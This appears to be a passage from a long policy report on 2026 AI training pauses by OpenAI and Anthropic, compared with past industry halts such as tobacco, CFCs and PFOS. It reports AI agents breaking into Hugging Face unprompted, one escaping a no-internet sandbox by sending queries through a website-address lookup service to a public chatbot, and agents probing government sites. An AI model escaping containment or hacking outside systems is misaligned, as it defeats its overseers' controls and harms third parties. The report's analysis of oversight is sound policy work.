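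Some work stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that its largest planned reinforcement learning run would wait until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment (that the model pursues the goals its developers intend). Many research projects involving OpenAI's new model Astra were also waiting for tougher security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

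OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. It had also found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and its written policy (section 9) had committed it to pausing development at that level. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused any development for safety reasons. The pause is some evidence that a written policy can affect what a developer does. But OpenAI was also dealing with an embarrassing break-in, so it is hard to say how much the policy contributed.

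The delay to Astra was short. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating, and within about a week it had begun releasing the model with what it considered adequate safeguards. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) explains that customers used Astra so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. At about the same time, Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to agree on a voluntary pause with its rivals.

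### Amodei's case for pacing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the fullest case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because developers were using AI to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, which alarmed him. It had done little economic damage, but he argued that more capable agents with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

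Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because he did not know what researchers would have done with the time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for such dangers was like studying human psychology in bacteria. The models of 2026 had shown many of the problems researchers wanted to solve, and he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

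He proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, above all China. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

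Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but he warned that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. In November he wrote that this lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. To gain the time he wanted, the United States would therefore need China's cooperation or a way to slow Chinese developers. Amodei supports both talks with China and limits on exports to it, but Anthropic controls neither.

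Rival chief executives endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were either an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour or an election stunt.

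Amodei never proposed a complete stop, and in the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology would bring great benefits, and that developers could make it safe. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

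Unlike Anthropic's formal policy, this promise makes no exception for careless rivals. But its condition is very hard to meet, because someone who saw a large chance of disaster could still believe that building AI safely was possible, and the promise would not require them to stop. Amodei also named no evidence that would change his mind. Like George Weissman's promise to close Philip Morris (section 4), the promise depends on what the company's own leaders believe.

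### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Customers could object to such an agreement, much as they object to price-fixing, because companies that compete less may give them a worse product for their money.

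American courts generally require evidence of an agreement, and rivals who publicly state the same opinion have not necessarily made one. The companies can also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic paused at different times and for different reasons. But even a weak lawsuit may discourage the private talks that a coordinated slowdown would require.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. That is true of unilateral pauses, which need nobody's permission, but a company that will stop only if its rivals do must be able to talk to them. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

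### OpenAI's pause in September and the White House accord

On 20 September an OpenAI agent escaped again. It was supposed to search for information without internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the agent used a service that looks up websites' numerical addresses to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff intervened about three minutes later. The incident was much less serious than the break-in, but it showed that August's security improvements had left a gap.

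OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers continued as normal, as 北京商报 notes, so the pause cost OpenAI no sales directly. The company announced the pause on 25 September and said it would resume after it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and had testers attack the system again. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

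These terms were clearer than those of the 1925 suspension of leaded petrol (section 5), because OpenAI said in advance what it had to do before resuming. But the condition covered only one gap in its network controls and another round of tests. OpenAI did not specify how badly a model would have to behave for training to stay on hold. It also judged for itself whether it had met the condition.

The incident had lasting effects. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped, even though that run already penalised escapes, and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. On 18 November it announced that it now trained its frontier models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order (日本時事新聞,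 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). These safeguards may matter more than the 11 lost days. OpenAI said it expected to pause again as other problems emerged (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

President Trump had little interest in making such pauses compulsory. That week he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. On 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still on hold, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

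Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a deliberately light one-page pact. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

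In the accord, Amodei's main American rivals backed his proposal for outside evaluators, at least on paper. The accord gave no comparable support to his proposal to limit the speed of progress. Basu summarised its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment methods and protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports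 that more than 100 employees were also moving to safety work.

Amodei also proposed a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that this version applies to each model that "advances the frontier". Anthropic can still sell the model during the wait, so the rule restricts its research more than its business.

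| | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest run and many Astra projects | Better security and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Closing the network gap and testing again |
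| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Better protection of weights and better alignment |
| Anthropic, after each frontier model | Use of the model to improve later ones | 14 days | None beyond the passage of time |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated the delay's effect using a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. His median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company may begin pretraining in January with better methods than it had in November.

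The 14-day wait looks more useful by this measure. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic applied it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland stressed that all these figures are very uncertain.

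A delay can also be worthwhile even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic wanted the time to improve both security and alignment. Security matters because a thief who stole the next model's weights could ignore every safeguard. If security or alignment is much better in January, the pretraining delay will have been useful, even if it has not set the company's research back.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay was a sacrifice for Anthropic. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the question if they saw its earlier training schedule and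 were free to publish their findings.

### What continued during the pauses

Developers released new models throughout the autumn. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Hassabis had endorsed pacing two months earlier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had been due to start pretraining their successor. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra.

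These releases do not directly contradict the companies' statements, because Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast under pacing. But the models' capabilities showed little sign of a slowdown. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published on 20 November, METR estimated the length of tasks that AI models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks, and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

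At that rate, the length grows by about 9% in 14 days, 30% in six weeks and 77% in 90 days. Pauses of these durations could hold back at most that much growth, and only if all progress stopped, which no company attempted. METR's measurement also came too early to reflect Anthropic's delay, which affects a model that does not yet exist.

The companies were also raising a great deal of money. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that in June Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development, days after it reportedly filed confidential plans to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before Amodei announced the training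 delay.

Altman, by contrast, postponed OpenAI's own stock market listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This was a real concession, since listed companies face more pressure for quick profits. But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and those investors will expect a return too.

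On the day the companies signed the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Basu, the story appeared while Altman was speaking at an OpenAI launch event for more independent AI products, including a personal assistant. If the report is accurate, OpenAI's July pause was a response to damage that some of its staff had tried to prevent.

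### Who checks the companies

Amodei's main answer to distrust is embedded evaluators, whom he compared to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. He said that Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

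The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission, he argued, would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. If Anthropic or its investors paid them well, they would lose their independence, and if they earned a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk, they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. In his view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

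On 20 October, the outside evaluator METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

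METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

This review counts against Karpf's prediction that a company's evaluators will become too friendly to criticise it. It supports his point about enforcement, since METR could publish its doubts but could not make Anthropic act on them. METR's main reason for thinking the risk low also weakens as models become more capable. METR later estimated that the length of tasks models can complete had roughly doubled between July and November.

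Amodei's November proposals partly answer Karpf. He asked for a law requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators and undergo testing by the government or licensed auditors. The law would also let the government block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. He opposed weakening companies' liability for harm or stopping states from passing stricter laws. Anthropic might still gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet, but it would no longer be free to revise them.

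### Would a longer pause be better?

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety research needs. He thinks it will take many years of slowdown to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

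Like Irving's temporary pause in section 1, this plan carries the risk of going first. Its success depends on whether China would respond with restraint or use the opportunity to catch up. Amodei expects it to catch up. There is little direct evidence either way, although Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei claims good choices can make the risks very small but gives no argument for this. He also disputes Anthropic's long-standing strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic tries to stay at the frontier while adopting responsible practices, so that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to adopt the same practices. Mowshowitz answers that this encourages rivals to copy Anthropic's racing as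 well as its practices, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its example is most effective when it is ahead. He admits in a footnote that its example would still have some effect if it were behind. This suggests that Anthropic could slow down somewhat without losing all its influence over safety.

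A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic with a rough calculation. If its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when they build it first and only 60% when anyone else does, they should expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. The calculation assumes that stopping would not influence anyone else. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 95%, stopping first would be the better choice as long as rivals were more than about 57% likely to follow. Anthropic's leaders, like those of every rival company, may also overestimate how much safer AI is when they build it themselves.

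Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, appealed to the companies' employees instead of their leaders. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026, urged staff who cared about safety to resign. Anthropic's strategy depends on such people choosing to work there, since it uses its reputation for safety to recruit. If many of them left, a developer would lose skilled workers, but it would also lose the employees most likely to argue for a pause or report a fake one.

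David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, was among those who had already left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

Many of those who stayed were worried too. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company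 might slow down or hold models back.

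## What the cases share, and where AI differs

In three of the eight cases below, a company agreed to give up a harmful product permanently before any law required it to. 3M did so with PFOS, and DuPont with CFCs and later PFOA. Each count of years starts when the company first had good evidence, as section 1 defines it, of the harm.

| Case | What it knew | What it promised | What it did | Did rivals replace it? | Was there a substitute? | What changed its conduct | Years from knowledge to halt |
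|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon and Mobil, oil | Probable dangerous warming, from about 1980 | Nothing | Cast doubt on the science, fought binding limits | No halt to replace | Few until the 2010s | Little so far; carbon prices and cheap clean energy reduce demand | No halt after about 46 |
| BP, oil and gas | Accepted the danger before its 2020 plan | 40% less output by 2030 | Weakened the plan in 2023, dropped it in 2025 | Yes, where it sold oilfields | Increasingly | High oil prices, then shareholders | No halt planned |
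| Cigarette makers | Strong link to cancer, from 1953–61 | Philip Morris: to close if its product was harmful | Disputed the evidence for over 40 years | No halt to replace | Few until e-cigarettes | Taxes, lawsuits, smoke-free rules | No halt after 65–73 |
| Ethyl, leaded petrol | Deaths of workers, by 1924; harm to the public only suspected | To end sales if anyone showed an actual danger | Suspended sales for about a year | No competitor sold it | Benzene and alcohol blends | Catalytic converters, then legal limits | About 1 to the suspension, 72 to the US ban |
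| 3M, PFOS | Deaths of newborn rats, 1998 | Nothing beforehand | Stopped production in 2000–02 | Only in small part | Related chemicals | Its own data and pressure from the EPA | 2 to the announcement, 4 to the end |
| DuPont, PFOA | Cancer in animals, by 1988 | In 2006, to work towards eliminating it by 2015 | Began its own production in 2002 | It replaced part of 3M's output | Possibly, from 1993 | Lawsuits and an EPA programme | About 27 |
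| DuPont, CFCs | Ozone loss if production grew, by 1986 | In 1975, to stop on "reputable evidence" | Resisted wider controls, then announced a phase-out | Little, because of the treaty | About five years away in 1986 | Measured ozone loss and the treaty | 2 to the announcement, about 9 to the end |
| Biologists, gene splicing | Only a suspected danger, 1974 | To wait for a safety meeting | Paused for about 7 months | No, all laboratories paused | Other research | Safety rules let most work resume | Under 1, on suspicion alone |

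### Patterns and exceptions

Evidence of harm did not by itself end any company's main business. The products that 3M gave up in 2000 brought in about 2% of its sales, and CFCs brought in about the same share of DuPont's, whereas a cigarette maker would have had to give up nearly everything it sold. Ethyl is a partial exception, because it stopped selling tetraethyl lead, the product its owners had created it to sell. But those owners, General Motors and Standard Oil, earned most of their money elsewhere, and Ethyl resumed sales the following year.

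Every halt by a company also followed outside pressure. Cities had banned leaded petrol before Ethyl withdrew it, the EPA was already negotiating with 3M, and governments had signed the Montreal Protocol before DuPont decided to phase out CFCs. The biologists of 1974 are the clearest exception. They stopped without being told to and without good evidence of harm, though they had little money at stake and expected to resume within months.

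The conditional promises of Philip Morris and DuPont achieved little on their own, and each company decided for itself whether the proof was sufficient. BP also gave up its promise, but everyone could see when it did because the promise had a number and a date.

Substitutes helped, but companies sometimes ignored them, as Ethyl's backers ignored benzene blends. Companies seem more likely to adopt a substitute when they can profit from it themselves, as DuPont expected to do with its replacements for CFCs.

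Eight cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, especially since several occurred together at 3M and in DuPont's CFC business. The length of each delay also depends heavily on the starting date. If we count from the 1974 paper on ozone, DuPont took 14 years to announce a phase-out, not two. 3M found PFOS in fish in the 1970s, so it arguably waited at least 20 years.

Anthropic and OpenAI depend entirely on AI, so they are closer to the cigarette makers than to 3M. Google could support itself with its advertising income. However, a developer that stops training new models can keep selling its existing ones, as OpenAI did during its pauses, while an oil company that stops producing soon has nothing to sell. A developer that halts therefore loses little revenue at first, but loses more as rivals release better models.

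### Who makes the comparison

In an interview with Anderson Cooper on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Amodei himself warned that AI companies could end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew of dangers but did not talk about them or prevent them. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he also said in the interview that the heads of a few technology companies should make fewer of the decisions about AI. Anthropic is much better than the cigarette makers were at talking about the danger, but doing so is not enough to prevent it.

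Other critics have different harms in mind. In *We've been here before!*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) argues that AI companies knowingly mislead the public to sell their products, and that they fund academic research much as tobacco companies did. She cites a 2021 paper by Abdalla and Abdalla that compares the two industries' funding of universities. But part of her complaint is that people wrongly believe these machines are intelligent. She accuses AI companies of overstating what their products can do, whereas cigarette makers understated the harm theirs could do.

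AI is most comparable to tobacco when the harm falls on the people who use the product. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes a suit by Florida against OpenAI, a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI, and court decisions that chatbots do not fall under Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Such cases could force companies to disclose internal documents and pay damages, as the tobacco cases did. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that Anthropic's safety policies have always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm existing chatbots do.

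Lawsuits are less useful against the catastrophes that Anthropic's policies cover. Courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a disaster as large as some of its own staff fear. To influence developers' decisions, courts have to act on smaller incidents that come first.

Engstrom and Rabin (2020) show how a strong resemblance between two products can mislead policymakers. Cigarettes and prescription opioids are both addictive and deadly, and both led to huge lawsuits. But they differ in how useful they are, how easily people can switch to something else, and how much demand depends on price. Because of these differences, they argue, restricting opioid supply is a much harder way to reduce the harm than it looks. Comparisons between AI and earlier industries need the same check for differences, starting with the conditions that helped or prevented earlier halts.

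### Reasons to expect more restraint

AI developers have publicly warned of the danger of their own technology. By contrast, several tobacco chief executives first acknowledged under oath that smoking causes disease in 1998, about four decades after executives learned of it, according to Nautilus. Anthropic's chief, Amodei, has also asked Congress for rules that would bind his own company. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that he wants the government to have clear legal authority to stop a model's release if an independent auditor finds unacceptable risks. The cigarette and oil companies spent decades fighting such rules.

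The AI industry as a whole has a worse record on regulation. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) reports a complaint by the campaign group Public Citizen that AI companies warned of cyberattacks after they had blocked regulation. A company can also admit a danger and keep selling the product indefinitely, as the cigarette maker Liggett did.

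A second reason for restraint is that AI developers and their families would share in the worst outcomes. Oil companies could partly protect themselves from climate change. In UCLA's *Ann Carlson on MSNBC*, the law professor Ann Carlson says they spent money fortifying their own assets against the changes they expected, while also funding disinformation. Nobody could protect themselves from an AI system that killed everyone. The consequences of AI might also come sooner. Most of DuPont's 1984 directors had retired or died before the public learned about PFOA, but Amodei's warning of a hijacked internet concerned the following 6 to 12 months.

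This applies much less to other dangers. If AI agents took over much of the internet and did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, as Amodei fears, most of the cost would fall on other companies and the public, as would the cost of widespread job losses. A developer could therefore take great care to avoid extinction and still neglect these harms.

The third advantage is that only a few companies can train the most capable models, so few would have to agree. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that four leading American developers endorsed a possible pause over a single weekend in September. The biologists' moratorium was easier to keep because few laboratories could splice genes in 1974. The group of leading AI developers may not stay small, however. Chinese start-ups make most of the best open models, which customers can run and adapt themselves, and some American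 companies already use them to save money.

### Reasons to expect less

Customers have no obvious substitute for a more capable AI model. A driver can switch from petrol to electricity and still reach the same place, but a company that wants a machine to do a week of programming on its own can only choose among AI developers or hire people. Open models also make it harder to restrict supply. Olson expects that if American developers slowed down and China did not, controlling AI could require limits on the use of Chinese models, which many American businesses would resist.

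The income at stake is also far larger than 2% of sales. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A developer with more to earn will stop alone only if it bears more of the harm itself.

Rivalry between states makes replacement harder to prevent. Leavy (2026) states the objection in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh those factors, nobody could assume that the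 United States would still control it.

Bauschard's questions weaken the case for racing at full speed, since a short Chinese lead might do little damage, but they do not make an agreement with China easier. Unlike CFC production, a training run leaves no trace in the air that other countries can measure, so governments would need access to data centres or to the companies themselves to check compliance.

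AI also leaves less time to respond. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the leading developers. The two years between 3M's rat study and its announcement were among the shortest delays in the table. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured in November 2026, it will grow about a hundredfold in two years, from 27 hours to 2,700, or more than a year of full-time work. The trend may well slow before then, but even one doubling can make a safety test out of date.

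The most serious difficulty is that the worst harm from AI is still a forecast. DuPont resisted controls on CFCs when scientists forecast a large loss of ozone, and gave up CFCs only after scientists had measured a much smaller loss. A loss of control over AI may not begin with a small, measurable harm, or the time between that harm and the worst one may be too short to act in. Forecasts of AI harm also have a weaker basis than Exxon's forecasts of warming, which its scientists could calculate from well-understood physics. Nobody has a tested model of how an AI system more capable than its makers would behave.

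Smaller incidents can partly fill this gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, and OpenAI paused some training soon afterwards. The break-in is good evidence that current training can produce harmful behaviour, but much weaker evidence that a later model would cause a catastrophe. By section 1's definition, unauthorised hacking by AI agents is now a known harm, while human extinction is a suspected one. The biologists' case shows that people can stop because of a suspicion, but they had far less to lose than AI developers do.

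### Large benefits and exaggerated dangers

Some people reject the comparison with tobacco because AI does so much more good, and fossil fuels are a better comparison. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes Amodei's hope that AI could find cures for most cancers and fit a century of medical progress into five or ten years. Cigarettes offer nothing like this, but fossil fuels brought heating, transport and cheap food along with the damage, and most of those benefits also went to people other than the producers.

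Large benefits are a strong argument against giving up AI permanently. They are a weaker argument against a slowdown, because a year's delay would postpone benefits such as new cures by about a year. Some people would die waiting for those cures, so the delay has to reduce the danger enough to justify that loss.

Others think the danger is imaginary. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the prospect of extinction completely unsubstantiated and says there is no sign of software gaining human awareness. He thinks talk of extinction distracts the public from corruption, from regulators that no longer work, and from companies that use automation to deny people health care or weaken unions. But he accepts that criminals could use AI to develop biological weapons or attack power grids, and that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast.

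Bode is right that nobody has shown extinction is likely. But his argument about awareness misses much of what developers fear. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only to pursue a goal competently in a way OpenAI had not intended, which did not require consciousness. His point about regulators applies to both kinds of harm, because an agency too weak to stop a company from misusing AI today would probably be too weak to stop a dangerous training run.

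In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers the related charge that companies invented the danger to promote themselves. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no ties to companies. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Alexander also shows that Amodei was debating the risk in 2013, before Amodei worked in the technology industry. In 2017, when Amodei was at OpenAI, an adviser he had hired proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. The adviser said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

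This is convincing evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't show that they are correct. A survey measures what researchers believe, and Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, one of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for deep learning, is not worried.

### A way to shut out competitors?

Olson reports that David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley suspect a slowdown arranged by the leading developers would preserve those developers' lead. Another investor, Gavin Baker, thinks Amodei is sincere but says that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Baker's objection is harder to answer than an accusation of plotting, because a rule can favour the company that proposes it whatever its motives.

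DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol partly because it expected to sell the replacements for CFCs, and the treaty still protected the ozone layer. This suggests that a rule can be good even when a company supports it out of self-interest. It is more useful to ask whom a particular rule would hold back. A compulsory wait before a developer can use a new frontier model to improve the next one mainly slows the leaders and gives others time to catch up. Expensive audits that every developer must pass would be harder on small companies than on Anthropic or Google. Lawmakers can reduce that problem by applying the audits only to the most capable models.

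Even unfounded suspicion can block a slowdown. Olson reports that sceptics in the industry reject METR as an evaluator because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. METR's critical review of Anthropic in October is some evidence of its independence, but a competitor that has to open its own laboratory to METR may want more evidence.

### Beliefs about danger and trust in rivals

Sincere concern about AI does not always make a developer more willing to stop. An Anthropic researcher has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic model gains access to third-party organization...*. A chief executive who agreed might still decide that stopping alone would achieve little. If rivals would replace nearly all of the company's work, the risk might fall only from 10% to 9.5%. An Anthropic statement quoted in Stephen Downes's commentary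 on Amodei's September essay makes much the same point, saying that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is".

In section 1's example, each firm bears a cost *s* for every unit that either firm makes, so both firms' products are equally dangerous. AI developers often believe that their own work is safer. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the people who build it, and that the right choices can make those risks very small. If each firm thinks a unit of its own product costs it 8 and a unit of its rival's costs it 16, the average is still 12.

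| What each firm believes | Both continue | Stops alone | Continues alone | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both products are equally dangerous (12 and 12) | −14 | −19.2 | −3.2 | 0 |
| Its own is half as dangerous as its rival's (8 and 16) | −14 | −25.6 | 3.2 | 0 |

The firms are equally worried in both rows, since each expects to lose 14 by racing. The first row is an assurance game, in which each firm will stop if it is sure that the other will. In the second, which is a prisoner's dilemma, a firm whose rival has stopped gains 3.2 by carrying on, because it takes over some of the rival's business and considers its own product fairly safe.

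Stopping alone becomes even less attractive. A firm whose rival continues will stop only if a unit of its own product costs it more than 10 plus 0.6 times what a unit of its rival's product costs it. If it thinks its own product is less than 60% as dangerous as its rival's, it will not stop alone, however great the danger. A careful developer could be right to believe this about a careless rival, but two developers could also both believe it about each other, in which case at least one would be wrong.

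When each firm would stop if the other did, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Small steps that others copy may build that trust. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's response to Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators: "we will do the same." That promise was easy to match, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would match a long halt. But evaluators inside both companies could tell each whether the other had stopped.

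### When commitments work in theory

An agreement that firms are tempted to break needs a penalty as well as information about rivals. At *s* = 8, a firm gains 3.2 by continuing after its rival has stopped, so a penalty of more than 3.2 would remove the temptation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies such penalties in a more detailed model.

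Two developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer can take precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move *v* times as fast. A winner that skipped them loses everything with probability *p*. If the prize is much larger than what the developers earn along the way, they do better as a group by taking precautions once

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

but careless development keeps spreading until

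*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

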